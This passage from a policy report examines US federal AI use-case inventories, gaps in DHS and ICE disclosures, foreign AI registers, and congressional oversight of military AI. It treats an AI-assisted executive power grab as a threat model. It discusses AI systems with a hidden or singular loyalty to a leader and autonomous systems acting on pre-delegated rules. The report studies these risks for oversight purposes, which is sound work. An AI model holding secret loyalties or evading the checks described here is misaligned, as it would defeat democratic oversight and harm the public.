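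An AI use is labeled high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that have legal force or make a material difference to people's rights or safety. M-25-21 presumes that some categories meet this test, including many uses in law enforcement and biometrics, but agency officials can decide that a particular system does not. High-impact uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. Once such a system is in full use, the agency must answer nine extra questions about these safeguards, only one of which requires an explanation in the agency's own words.

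An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after deciding in writing that it would increase overall risk or hinder critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

Finally, the agency sends its list to OMB and decides what the public will see. It may withhold anything that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would protect, but should remove only the sensitive details. It may not withhold an entry to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. This is a good rule, but the officials who apply it are the same ones whom disclosure would embarrass.

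According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, OMB confirmed that it is the only office agencies have to report to. The president's own office therefore holds the fullest list of civilian AI, and Congress has no automatic right to more than the public version.

### Counting the 2025 inventory

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, and agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported the most uses overall, with 447, followed by NASA with 425.

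News reports give two different growth rates. Government Executive compares the 3,611 uses with a 2024 total of 1,757, an increase of 105 per cent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70 per cent. FedScoop reported elsewhere that the 2024 inventory "ultimately" held 2,133 uses, which makes the increase 69 per cent. The lower total was probably an early count, made before some agencies had reported, so 69 per cent, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also gives, is the better figure.

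Even that figure overstates how fast the government adopted AI. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman said the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI. It had started to include research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51 per cent. Other agencies may also have changed what they count, so the totals don't show how much of the remaining growth is real.

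The quality of the entries was low at first but has improved. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every use of AI. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their entries, and two had listed things that were not AI. Agencies reported much more in 2024, after the Biden administration tightened the rules, but the 2025 inventory lost some of that detail. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had previously described how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses and now said less about it.

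### Labels removed before the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact AI uses or end those uses. They could also avoid the deadline by reclassifying a use as not high-impact. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that date, with some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label.

The share of uses in the riskiest category had already fallen from about 16 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Trump administration had replaced Biden's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with a single one and changed the test. NASA's research projects also enlarged the total. Still, agencies decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact did not qualify as such. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the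 inventory, said many agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Agencies can make that argument about almost any system in which a person makes the final decision. An official who acts on an AI-generated list of names can say the decision was their own. Friedler suggests asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer and harder to evade. That test would also cover many more systems, some of them trivial, and agencies might then treat the safeguards as paperwork.

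A memorandum can narrow the label for the whole government. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, reported that the federal personnel office had advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards. Hiring matters a good deal to a leader who wants a loyal civil service, and this change required no vote in Congress.

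Many of the uses that kept the label had unfinished safeguards. Hansen's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment when the Justice Department published its inventory. FedScoop noted that the FBI had already put them into service. The inventory served its purpose here, because the public learned of the gap from the agency itself before the deadline.

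### The Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the hardest test of the inventory so far. It includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Both use AI to find and identify people, many of whom have little power to object. Mackler (2026) argues in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that the dangers O'Keefe and colleagues predict for executive AI are already visible there.

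#### Missing entries

In October 2024 the legal group Just Futures Law and two partners sued for records about AI at DHS, as the group recounts in *Reining in AI Surveillance*. According to Mackler, the records released in the case show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but the public inventory listed only 23.

This comparison is inexact. Immigration Impact counted 23 ICE uses in the 2024 inventory, which DHS published in December of that year, so the public figure seems to be several months newer than the internal one. ICE may have retired some tools in the meantime or combined several in one entry, and the law may have allowed it to leave others out. But the 2023 list had only 39 uses for all the immigration agencies together, compared with 105 in the 2024 list, so the public may have seen even less in May. At CBP the two sources nearly agree, with 62 active systems in the internal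 records and about 60 on the public page.

An audit by DHS's inspector general is stronger evidence, because it compared the department's internal inventory with the public one. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reported that the audit found 66 uses that DHS had excluded from public reporting without a formal justification. DHS had recorded 13 uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The inspector general also found that DHS had no formal process to identify, review and validate its inventory data, Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported. GAO had earlier found the opposite kind of error, in which one of the two cybersecurity uses that DHS listed was not AI.

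Carelessness could explain most of the inaccuracies in these registers. That makes little difference to the public, because a department that publishes an inaccurate list by accident could easily publish one on purpose.

#### Generous labels

The inventory DHS published in January 2026 lists 238 AI uses, according to *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026). DHS labelled 55 of them high-impact and 134 not high-impact. It initially presumed the other 49 were high-impact but then judged that they were not.

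The most disputed of the 49 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. DHS argues that ELITE only supplies address data, which officers check before deciding what to do. A leaked user guide described a map of potential deportation targets, with a confidence score for each address. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* cites an ICE official's testimony that the agency uses the tool to find neighbourhoods to raid. All three accounts may be accurate, because an officer can check every address and still go only to the neighbourhoods the software picked out.

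Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the human-review defence a fallacy. Mackler gives an example of why review can mean little. ICE plans to hire nearly 30 contractors to monitor social media around the clock and has bought access to a platform that can analyse more than eight billion posts a day, so the contractors will see only the posts the software selects.

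#### Unfinished and deleted safeguards

Hendrix found that the risk-management fields were more than 80 per cent empty across the DHS inventory. However, DHS must answer most of those questions only for high-impact uses in full operation. High-impact uses make up 23 per cent of the inventory, so about 77 per cent of the answers could be blank even if DHS had followed the rules.

Individual entries are more informative. ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints against government records, in May 2025, but it first appeared in the inventory eight months later. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported that ICE had still not finished an impact assessment or its monitoring rules, and had neither a fail-safe nor an appeal process. Hendrix cites a case in which the app misidentified a woman twice during a raid.

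DHS posted an updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. It had filled in most of the missing safeguards, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found several odd changes:

- CBP removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers, gave no reason and erased the answers about safeguards that it had already provided.
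- ICE moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, where the safeguards are not compulsory, although the tool had gone into operation in September 2025. It also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been in service since June 2025. The January inventory had described it as not yet deployed.
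- An assistant for the airport security agency's help staff disappeared from the list without explanation.

Some of the update's changes were improvements. The airport security agency reclassified one screening tool as high-impact, and ICE listed its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond, as retired. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the translation entry for naming the supplier and the risks, although it came a year late. The changes were visible only because people had kept the January version and compared it with the new one.

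By then, the response to the monitoring question in the Mobile Fortify entry was "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes points out that the entry included no results and no error rate.

#### A complete form and an uninformed public

In February 2026, GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. Eight months later, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's own minimal standards. According to EconoTimes, they argued that the public cannot judge the risks of particular systems from what DHS publishes.

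The two findings conflict less than they seem to. GAO's finding was about whether the information was in the filing, and did not establish whether the systems were accurate or how they affected people. A complete form can still give the reader almost no information, particularly when most answers come from a menu.

A new DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. It kept a ban on improper large-scale surveillance but let the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Bowman's objection that the officer can do this without independent review and without telling Congress or the public. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's separate rules on reporting waived safeguards still apply, but a waiver of the department's own surveillance ban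 could remain secret.

Much of what the public knows about AI at ICE came from outside the inventory. 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify before DHS listed it, and in July 2026 it obtained an internal list of dozens of surveillance tools, as Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) recounts. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* describes systems on that list for analysing email, extracting data from phones and mapping events over time. Lawsuits can produce similar detail, but slowly. The ICE figures that Mackler compared in August 2026 were more than two years old.

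### Registers in other countries

Other governments have tried stronger laws, different recipients and more precise rules about risk, but none has solved the problem of police and security uses.

| System | Legal force | Main exemptions | Compliance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk AI | Binding regulation | Military and national security uses fall outside the law; police and migration entries are not public | No record yet, because the duties do not start until December 2027 | For companies, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
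| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Government policy, compulsory for central departments since 2024 | National security and other sensitive information | Slow: 33 records by January 2025 | None |
| Canadian algorithmic impact assessment | Treasury Board directive | National security systems | A few dozen published assessments | Internal management measures |
| French rules on public algorithms | Statute of 2016 | Bodies with fewer than 50 staff; defence and public security secrets | Patchy | A fully automated decision is void if the notice to the person omits the algorithm |
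| Dutch Algorithm Register | Government policy, with no general statutory duty | Sensitive police, defence and intelligence uses | More than 1,000 entries, uneven in detail | None |

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding registration rules. Companies must register most kinds of high-risk system before selling them, and public authorities must register their own use. An authority that finds a system missing from the database may not use it. In the United States, by contrast, an agency can use a tool for months before reporting it.

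In the EU register, entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section open only to the European Commission and certain national supervisors. Journalists and voters therefore could not see the entry for an EU counterpart of Mobile Fortify, while the American public can read a thin entry for Mobile Fortify itself. But the Commission does not answer to any national leader, so it could notice a problem that a prime minister wanted to hide. The American inventory has no such outside recipient. It is unknown how well the Commission would use the information. The duties were to begin in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

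British government policy, though not law, requires departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. These records can be more informative than American entries, since they cover how the tool works, who is responsible for it and how people can challenge a decision. But nearly a year after the requirement became compulsory, departments had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

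Canada deals more directly with the problem of agencies choosing their own label. Before an automated decision system goes into service, officials complete a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more outside review and more human involvement. Officials can still slant their answers, but they have to do so question by question in a document that the government publishes. An American agency, by contrast, can write one sentence about the "principal basis". Canada's few dozen assessments cannot cover all the automated decisions of a national government, but in late 2025 it added a broader register with about 400 systems.

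French law requires agencies to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals, and to tell a person when an algorithm contributed to a decision. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without that notice has been void. This gives the affected person a reason to check and a remedy in court, whereas an error in the American inventory rarely harms anyone enough for them to sue. But the penalty covers only decisions with no human involvement, so an agency may be able to avoid it by having an official approve each one with a click.

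The Dutch register is large but mostly voluntary, and a court ruling is the more useful Dutch precedent for restraining an executive. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag possible welfare fraud. The state had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, and the court held that the legislation was too opaque to be compatible with the right to private life. The secrecy counted against the government, and the court did not need the details of the model to end its use. The ruling was effective because Dutch judges were independent and the government obeyed them.

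### What a register could reveal about a power grab

A gradual executive power grab would leave some traces in a register. The FBI listed 19 AI uses in 2024 and 50 in 2025, and ICE added 25 in about six months. A reader can see which agencies are acquiring tools to find, rank and identify people, who supplies the tools, and whether basic safeguards exist. Someone who follows the entries for several years could notice a tool built for immigration spreading to tax or election officials.

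The 2025 inventory already lists uses of AI that come close to the presidential control Rozenshtein describes. FedScoop found two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of HHS, that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. An OMB official suggested that AI could also check policy documents for consistency with "presidential intent". Supporters would call this ordinary management by an elected president. Congress and the public can debate that claim because the inventory discloses the tools, though disclosure alone cannot resolve it.

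A register can also raise false alarms. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out that using AI for nuclear reactors and for classifying prisoners sounds alarming, although engineers have long used automatic control in reactors and prisons have used statistical scores for decades. Opponents of any president can find something that looks sinister among more than 3,600 short entries, and a real warning could easily be lost among them.

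The official claim in an entry may be its most valuable part. DHS wrote in its entry that ELITE does not serve as a principal basis for significant decisions. After an ICE official testified about how the agency uses it to choose neighbourhoods, critics could compare the testimony with the entry. Without the entry, the department could have changed its account. A false entry is also risky for the official who writes it, since investigators might later ask who approved the text.

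The inventory would miss much more. In the example of a tax authority that moves opposition donors up its list, the inventory should show that an AI system selects people for investigation, but not that the president's aide changed the settings. No field records whose instructions the system puts first, so a system with singular loyalty could have a complete and truthful entry. A secret loyalty would not appear because the agency would not know about it.

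The inventory also leaves out the parts of government where a power grab would be most likely to start. Military and intelligence systems are exempt. Brookings notes that the inventory does not account for AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's efficiency office. Police agencies can withhold sensitive tools, and their lists go out of date quickly. Later in 2026, an FBI official said the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*. Some of the uses missing from the 50 public entries must have been added since the inventory, but readers cannot tell how many.

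Entries also appear late. A system that an agency starts using the day after it publishes its inventory could run for almost a year before it is listed, and the DHS cases suggest that delays of eight to twelve months are realistic. Disclosure after that long might help against slow backsliding, but it would come too late to help against a self-coup.

Some of these weaknesses would be easy to fix. Congress could make the duty permanent before February 2028, require agencies to register high-impact systems before using them, and preserve every earlier version of the register so that nobody has to catch deletions by hand. It could also add a question about whose instructions a system follows when instructions conflict. The most important change would be to send the full list, including withheld entries, to someone outside the president's control and give that person authority to inspect the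 systems. Readers of the public list could not have known that 66 uses at DHS were missing, but the inspector general found them because auditors could see the internal list.

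## Reporting on military and intelligence AI

Autonomous weapons, surveillance tools and target-finding software would be more useful to a leader planning a power grab than almost anything on a civilian AI register. Armies and intelligence agencies run most of these systems and can legally keep nearly all of them off public lists. Some legislators learn about a few through confidential reports. Congress designed the oldest of those reports for events that unfold over days, such as sending troops abroad.

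### What the exemptions cover

The American inventory omits military, intelligence and other national security AI. The Biden administration's rules had a similar exemption, which Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* called a large carve-out that could seriously affect individual rights.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that a government or contractor uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A battlefield surveillance system therefore comes under the Act once the police use it for ordinary law enforcement. A prime minister could still claim that monitoring a demonstration is a matter of national security. The EU's Court of Justice has held, in cases about telephone data, that such a claim is not enough to exempt a government from EU law. But a court cannot review the claim if the system's existence is kept secret.

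For about 20 months, American national security agencies had to list their riskiest AI systems. Patel (2025) explains in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 required annual inventories of systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but didn't require agencies to publish them. Agencies also had wide discretion to waive the memorandum's safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

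President Trump rescinded that memorandum on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has no comparable list of banned uses, high-impact uses and minimum safeguards, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days to write new rules for national security AI, including reporting requirements, and to issue a classified annex. Every recipient it names for a report or strategy works for the president.

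### The double black box

Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, describes two layers of obscurity, and each one obstructs different people.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to scrutinize military and intelligence AI. Someone who suspects that military software selected them for surveillance will struggle to prove it in court, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the evidence. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. Journalists and voters may not know that such software is in use.

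The inner layer is the difficulty of explaining what an AI system does, which obstructs even people with access. Patel's review of Deeks's book gives examples. A government lawyer with every necessary clearance may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of a congressional committee may not know how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, or whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

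Giving more people clearance to see a classified AI system doesn't make its workings easier to understand, and better explanations don't help people who never receive them. Engineers who could spot a problem often lack clearance, and legislators who have it lack an engineer to help them evaluate the system.

Secrecy is probably a larger obstacle to detecting an AI-assisted power grab than the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs. Inspectors could discover that a system's instructions rank the president above the courts by reading them, and then test whether the system follows them, without being able to explain why it recommended a particular target. They would need a much better understanding of the model only to find a secret loyalty.

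Deeks's Just Security essay *The Double Black Box* also treats allied governments and technology companies as checks, because they see some of the tools and have things the government needs. Allies would be of limited help against a domestic power grab because they see the tools the United States uses in joint operations, not those it might use on its own citizens. Patel doubts that companies will restrain agencies they want to sell to, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows that a supplier can at least object publicly. Most of the oversight therefore falls to Congress, and Deeks recommends that it borrow from the reports it already receives.

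### What Congress learns, and when

The defence committees in this table are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Report | Recipients | Timing | What recipients can do and say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action finding | Both intelligence committees, or only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary cases | Normally before the operation; otherwise "in a timely fashion", with reasons for the delay | Object in private or seek to cut funding, but not veto the operation or reveal secrets |
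| War Powers report | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | Within 48 hours, then at least every six months | Debate the unclassified parts publicly and vote on ending the operation |
| Notice of a sensitive military cyber operation | Defence committees | Within 48 hours after the operation | Question officials, usually in closed session |
| Briefing on changes to the autonomous weapons directive (fiscal 2024 act) | Defence committees | Within 30 days after a change | Hold hearings or change the law; the directive itself is public |
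| Report on lethal autonomous weapons (fiscal 2025 act) | Defence committees | Yearly until the end of 2029 | Question approvals and deployments; discuss unclassified parts |
| Notice of a waiver (fiscal 2026 act) | Defence committees | Within 30 days after the waiver | Discuss the unclassified notice openly, but not a classified annex |

#### Covert action

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can put the finding in writing up to 48 hours after the decision, but a finding cannot approve an operation retroactively or authorise anyone to break the law.

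The same statute bans covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or the media. This comes close to outlawing one kind of power grab, but the reporting duty does little to enforce the ban. A president who secretly used military propaganda software on American voters would not sign a finding about it, so the committees would receive no report.

When the president limits notice to the eight leaders, they usually cannot consult their colleagues or staff. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would protect a member of Congress from prosecution for reading a secret aloud in the chamber, but colleagues could take away the member's committee seat. The intelligence committees can also vote to publish classified material, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. The House committee voted in 2018 to release a memorandum on FBI surveillance, but President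 Trump agreed to its release, so the vote did not test what happens when a president objects.

#### War powers

A War Powers report must explain why the president sent forces, under what legal authority, and how long the operation is likely to last. If the forces are in hostilities, the president must withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. This rule is stronger than a notice requirement because the forces must withdraw if Congress does nothing.

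Presidents have weakened the War Powers Resolution by interpreting "hostilities" narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. Autonomous weapons would let presidents make that argument much more often. Congress also wrote the law with foreign wars in mind, and it is doubtful whether a president would have to file a report after ordering armed robots to surround the Capitol.

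#### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Congress's annual defence authorisation acts deal with AI more directly. They mostly build on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's published policy that people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

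The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about each waiver, including why it was granted, which weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. The notice must be unclassified, which makes it more useful to an alarmed legislator than a secret briefing. However, the Pentagon can use the weapon for up to 30 days before notifying the committees. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act also doesn't require an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

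The same act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the most powerful systems may have far fewer. The threshold is particularly unsuited to detecting exclusive access, since a planning tool used only by the defense secretary and 20 aides would fall well below it.

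The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was unfinished in the autumn of 2026. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. By mid-October the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

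The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would help with accidents, but it might never include a case where a weapon perfectly carries out an unlawful order, because the weapon has not malfunctioned. The committee also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

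### The telephone records programme

The best-known test of closed reporting in the United States was the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which did not involve AI. The records, collected from 2001, included the numbers and duration of calls but not the conversations. The program began on President Bush's authority alone. In 2006 a secret surveillance court approved it under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that practically everyone's records were relevant.

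Members of the intelligence committees knew about the programme. Before Congress voted to extend section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the executive prepared a classified summary for other members to read in a secure room. But in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass on the letter offering the summary, so some of the dozens of newly elected members voted to extend the law without knowing what the government used it for.

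Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, knew and objected. In May 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans learned how the government interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", but he could not say what the interpretation was. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false but could not correct it in public.

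On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The American Civil Liberties Union sued within a week. It could show that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records affected it because it was a customer of the phone company named in the order. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch, reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end bulk collection a month later.

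Closed oversight had done some good. In 2009 the government admitted to the secret court that the NSA had been checking incoming records against thousands of numbers that did not meet the legal standard, and the court restricted the agency's access until it fixed the problem. The judges could enforce the programme's rules in secret, but they heard only from the government, which had no interest in arguing that the whole programme was illegal.

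In July 2013, after the programme became public, the House narrowly rejected an attempt to defund it, so secrecy was not the only reason it had lasted. Reform took two years even though the facts were widely reported. At that pace, courts and legislators could respond too late to stop a leader who needed only a few months to take control of the police.

Private briefings may be more useful against a power grab than this case suggests. Leaders of both parties supported the telephone programme, and it survived a change of president. But if a president used military AI against the opposition, the opposition's members on the committee would have strong reason to act. They would still face Wyden's problem, because they would need the support of colleagues, judges and voters who did not have the same information.

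### Operations faster than any report

Every deadline in the table is too long for the cyberattack that Rozenshtein imagines, in which an American system disrupts a foreign military's networks within three minutes. The system estimates a 99.7 per cent chance that an intrusion is preparation for a later attack. It rejects watching, probing back and blocking, and selects a counterattack that disables air defences and destabilises power grids. A notice within 48 hours would inform Congress only after the operation had happened, and possibly after the foreign government had responded.

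AI already lets the military select far more targets before a report is due. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, about ten times as many as it could process before it had Maven, its AI targeting platform. A War Powers report submitted at the deadline would have come after the military had selected these targets, although the attacks were not autonomous like those Rozenshtein describes.

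Congress could address this problem by requiring the executive to disclose the system's rules when it adopts them. Rozenshtein's system acts on "pre-delegated protocols", which somebody had to write and approve long before 3:47 a.m. The disclosure would cover what the system may attack, how certain it must be, whether it may act inside the United States, and who can change the settings. Legislators would then have months to object instead of minutes.

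Congress has taken steps toward this before. After the White House withheld from Congress a 2018 presidential order that loosened the approval process for cyber operations, the fiscal 2020 defence act required the secretary of defense to notify the armed services committees when the president delegates authority for such operations. One of the 2026 Senate bills would also give legislators a decision to make, because it would exempt certain autonomous weapons from review only if Congress received notice of their intended use and did not object.

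A system's written rules may reveal little about how it behaves. For example, a simulation might show that a system told to "respond proportionately to hostile reconnaissance" would black out a city. Legislators would therefore need test results as well, and Patel asks whether they and their staff could evaluate those results. Patel also points out that notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas a battlefield AI system may run all day. Congress would have to decide in advance which of the system's decisions are serious enough to report. Rozenshtein warns that a president could veto a law requiring these reports or interpret it narrowly.

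Even so, only disclosure of the rules can come early enough, provided that it comes before they take effect. The Pentagon already has to explain changes to the autonomous weapons directive, but it can wait until 30 days after a change to do so.

### The case for secrecy

Governments have strong reasons to hide how military AI works. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Voters would benefit from knowing this, but an enemy could use the same information to move tanks when it snows.

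Publishing a system's thresholds could be worse. If a foreign government knew that an American system counterattacked at 99 per cent certainty, it could keep its intrusions just below that level. It could also fake an attack from a third country's computers and provoke the United States into hitting the wrong target.

Disclosing training data can expose intelligence sources, since a model that recognises a secret missile launcher must have learned from pictures of it. Allies may stop sharing information if they expect it to be published. A supplier's name, a budget and the location of a test may each be harmless alone, but together they could show an adversary what a weapon is for. Uncertainty can also deter an attack, because a country may hold back if it doesn't know what it faces.

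Confidential reporting does not remove these risks, because every additional recipient might leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. With eight recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 per cent. With all 535 members of Congress, it exceeds 99 per cent. In reality, the chances differ between recipients and are not independent, but there is still good reason to limit the number of recipients.

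Secrecy even offers some protection against power grabs, because a foreign power that knew which models an army used and who trained them would have a better idea where to plant a secret loyalty.

These arguments are much stronger for technical and operational details than for the basic rules of command. An enemy gains little from knowing that American military systems are forbidden to help close the legislature and must obey the courts. It might exploit such rules, for example by forging a court order to make a weapon stand down, but engineers can guard against forged orders without hiding the rules from citizens.

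### Ways to disclose less than everything

Technical staff with security clearances would help with both layers of Deeks's double black box. Deeks suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff. Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI with cleared experts, and would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Staff who work for Congress are the safer choice, because a president can remove overseers inside the executive. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board that had investigated the telephone programme, which left the board without a quorum. But experts cannot make Congress act, and Deeks notes that competition with China gives both parties reasons to avoid close scrutiny.

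Opposition legislators are the most likely to want to make classified information public. They already sit on the intelligence and defence committees, but the majority can usually outvote them when they want to publish something. Congress could let a minority of a committee demand a declassification review with a fixed deadline, which Wyden could have used instead of hinting. The executive would normally carry out the review, which is a weakness, so the full chamber would need to keep the final say.

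Delayed publication protects current operations, but officials can make the delay very long. The military used Maven in the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and the public learned of this from a journalist's book in March 2026. A law could set a release date and require officials to justify each extension. AI may speed up declassification. According to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), the Pentagon announced a pilot programme in October 2026 to manage classification with AI, partly because it considered its declassification procedures outdated. The same tools could also help officials classify more documents more quickly.

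Agencies can publish some numbers immediately. The government already discloses how many people it targets under one foreign surveillance programme, nearly 300,000 in 2024, without naming them. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief stated in a court filing that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, so the department evidently thought that figure was safe to release. A yearly count of autonomous weapons, waivers and military AI systems operating inside the United States would probably do no more harm than these disclosures. Counts can show growth, but they are a poor way to detect a system that obeys only the president, because it would raise the total by only one.

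Disclosing the rules of command would therefore be more useful against a power grab than disclosing numbers. Some of these rules are already public. Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and it defines that chain as the line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". On its face, this definition does not entitle a president to an AI system's obedience in an unlawful operation. But it does not specify who decides what is lawful, or what the system should do when a president and a court disagree.

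## What AI developers must disclose about capabilities

Rules about whom an AI system should obey don't describe what the system can do. The companies that build the most advanced models are the first to learn what those models can do. Whether a legislature, a court or an opposition party also finds out depends on what the companies must report and to whom.

Opponents of a power grab need information about AI capabilities to prepare for what a leader could do, because a record of uses covers only what the leader has already done. Suppose the people who run a parliament's computers believe breaking in would take a skilled team several weeks. If a new model can do it in an afternoon, their defences are inadequate, and they won't learn this from a register of uses until someone has used the model. An opposition party won't look for signs that a model is holding persuasive private conversations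 with a million voters if it doesn't know a model can do this. A court may order a leader to stop one programme without realising that an AI planner has already prepared ten substitutes. Military officers may overestimate how much the leader still needs them if they don't know how well drones now work without soldiers.

Officials can hide an AI system by leaving it off a register, but the capabilities of the best existing models still limit what they can do with it. Opponents who know those capabilities can therefore estimate the worst case even if the government lies about how it uses AI.

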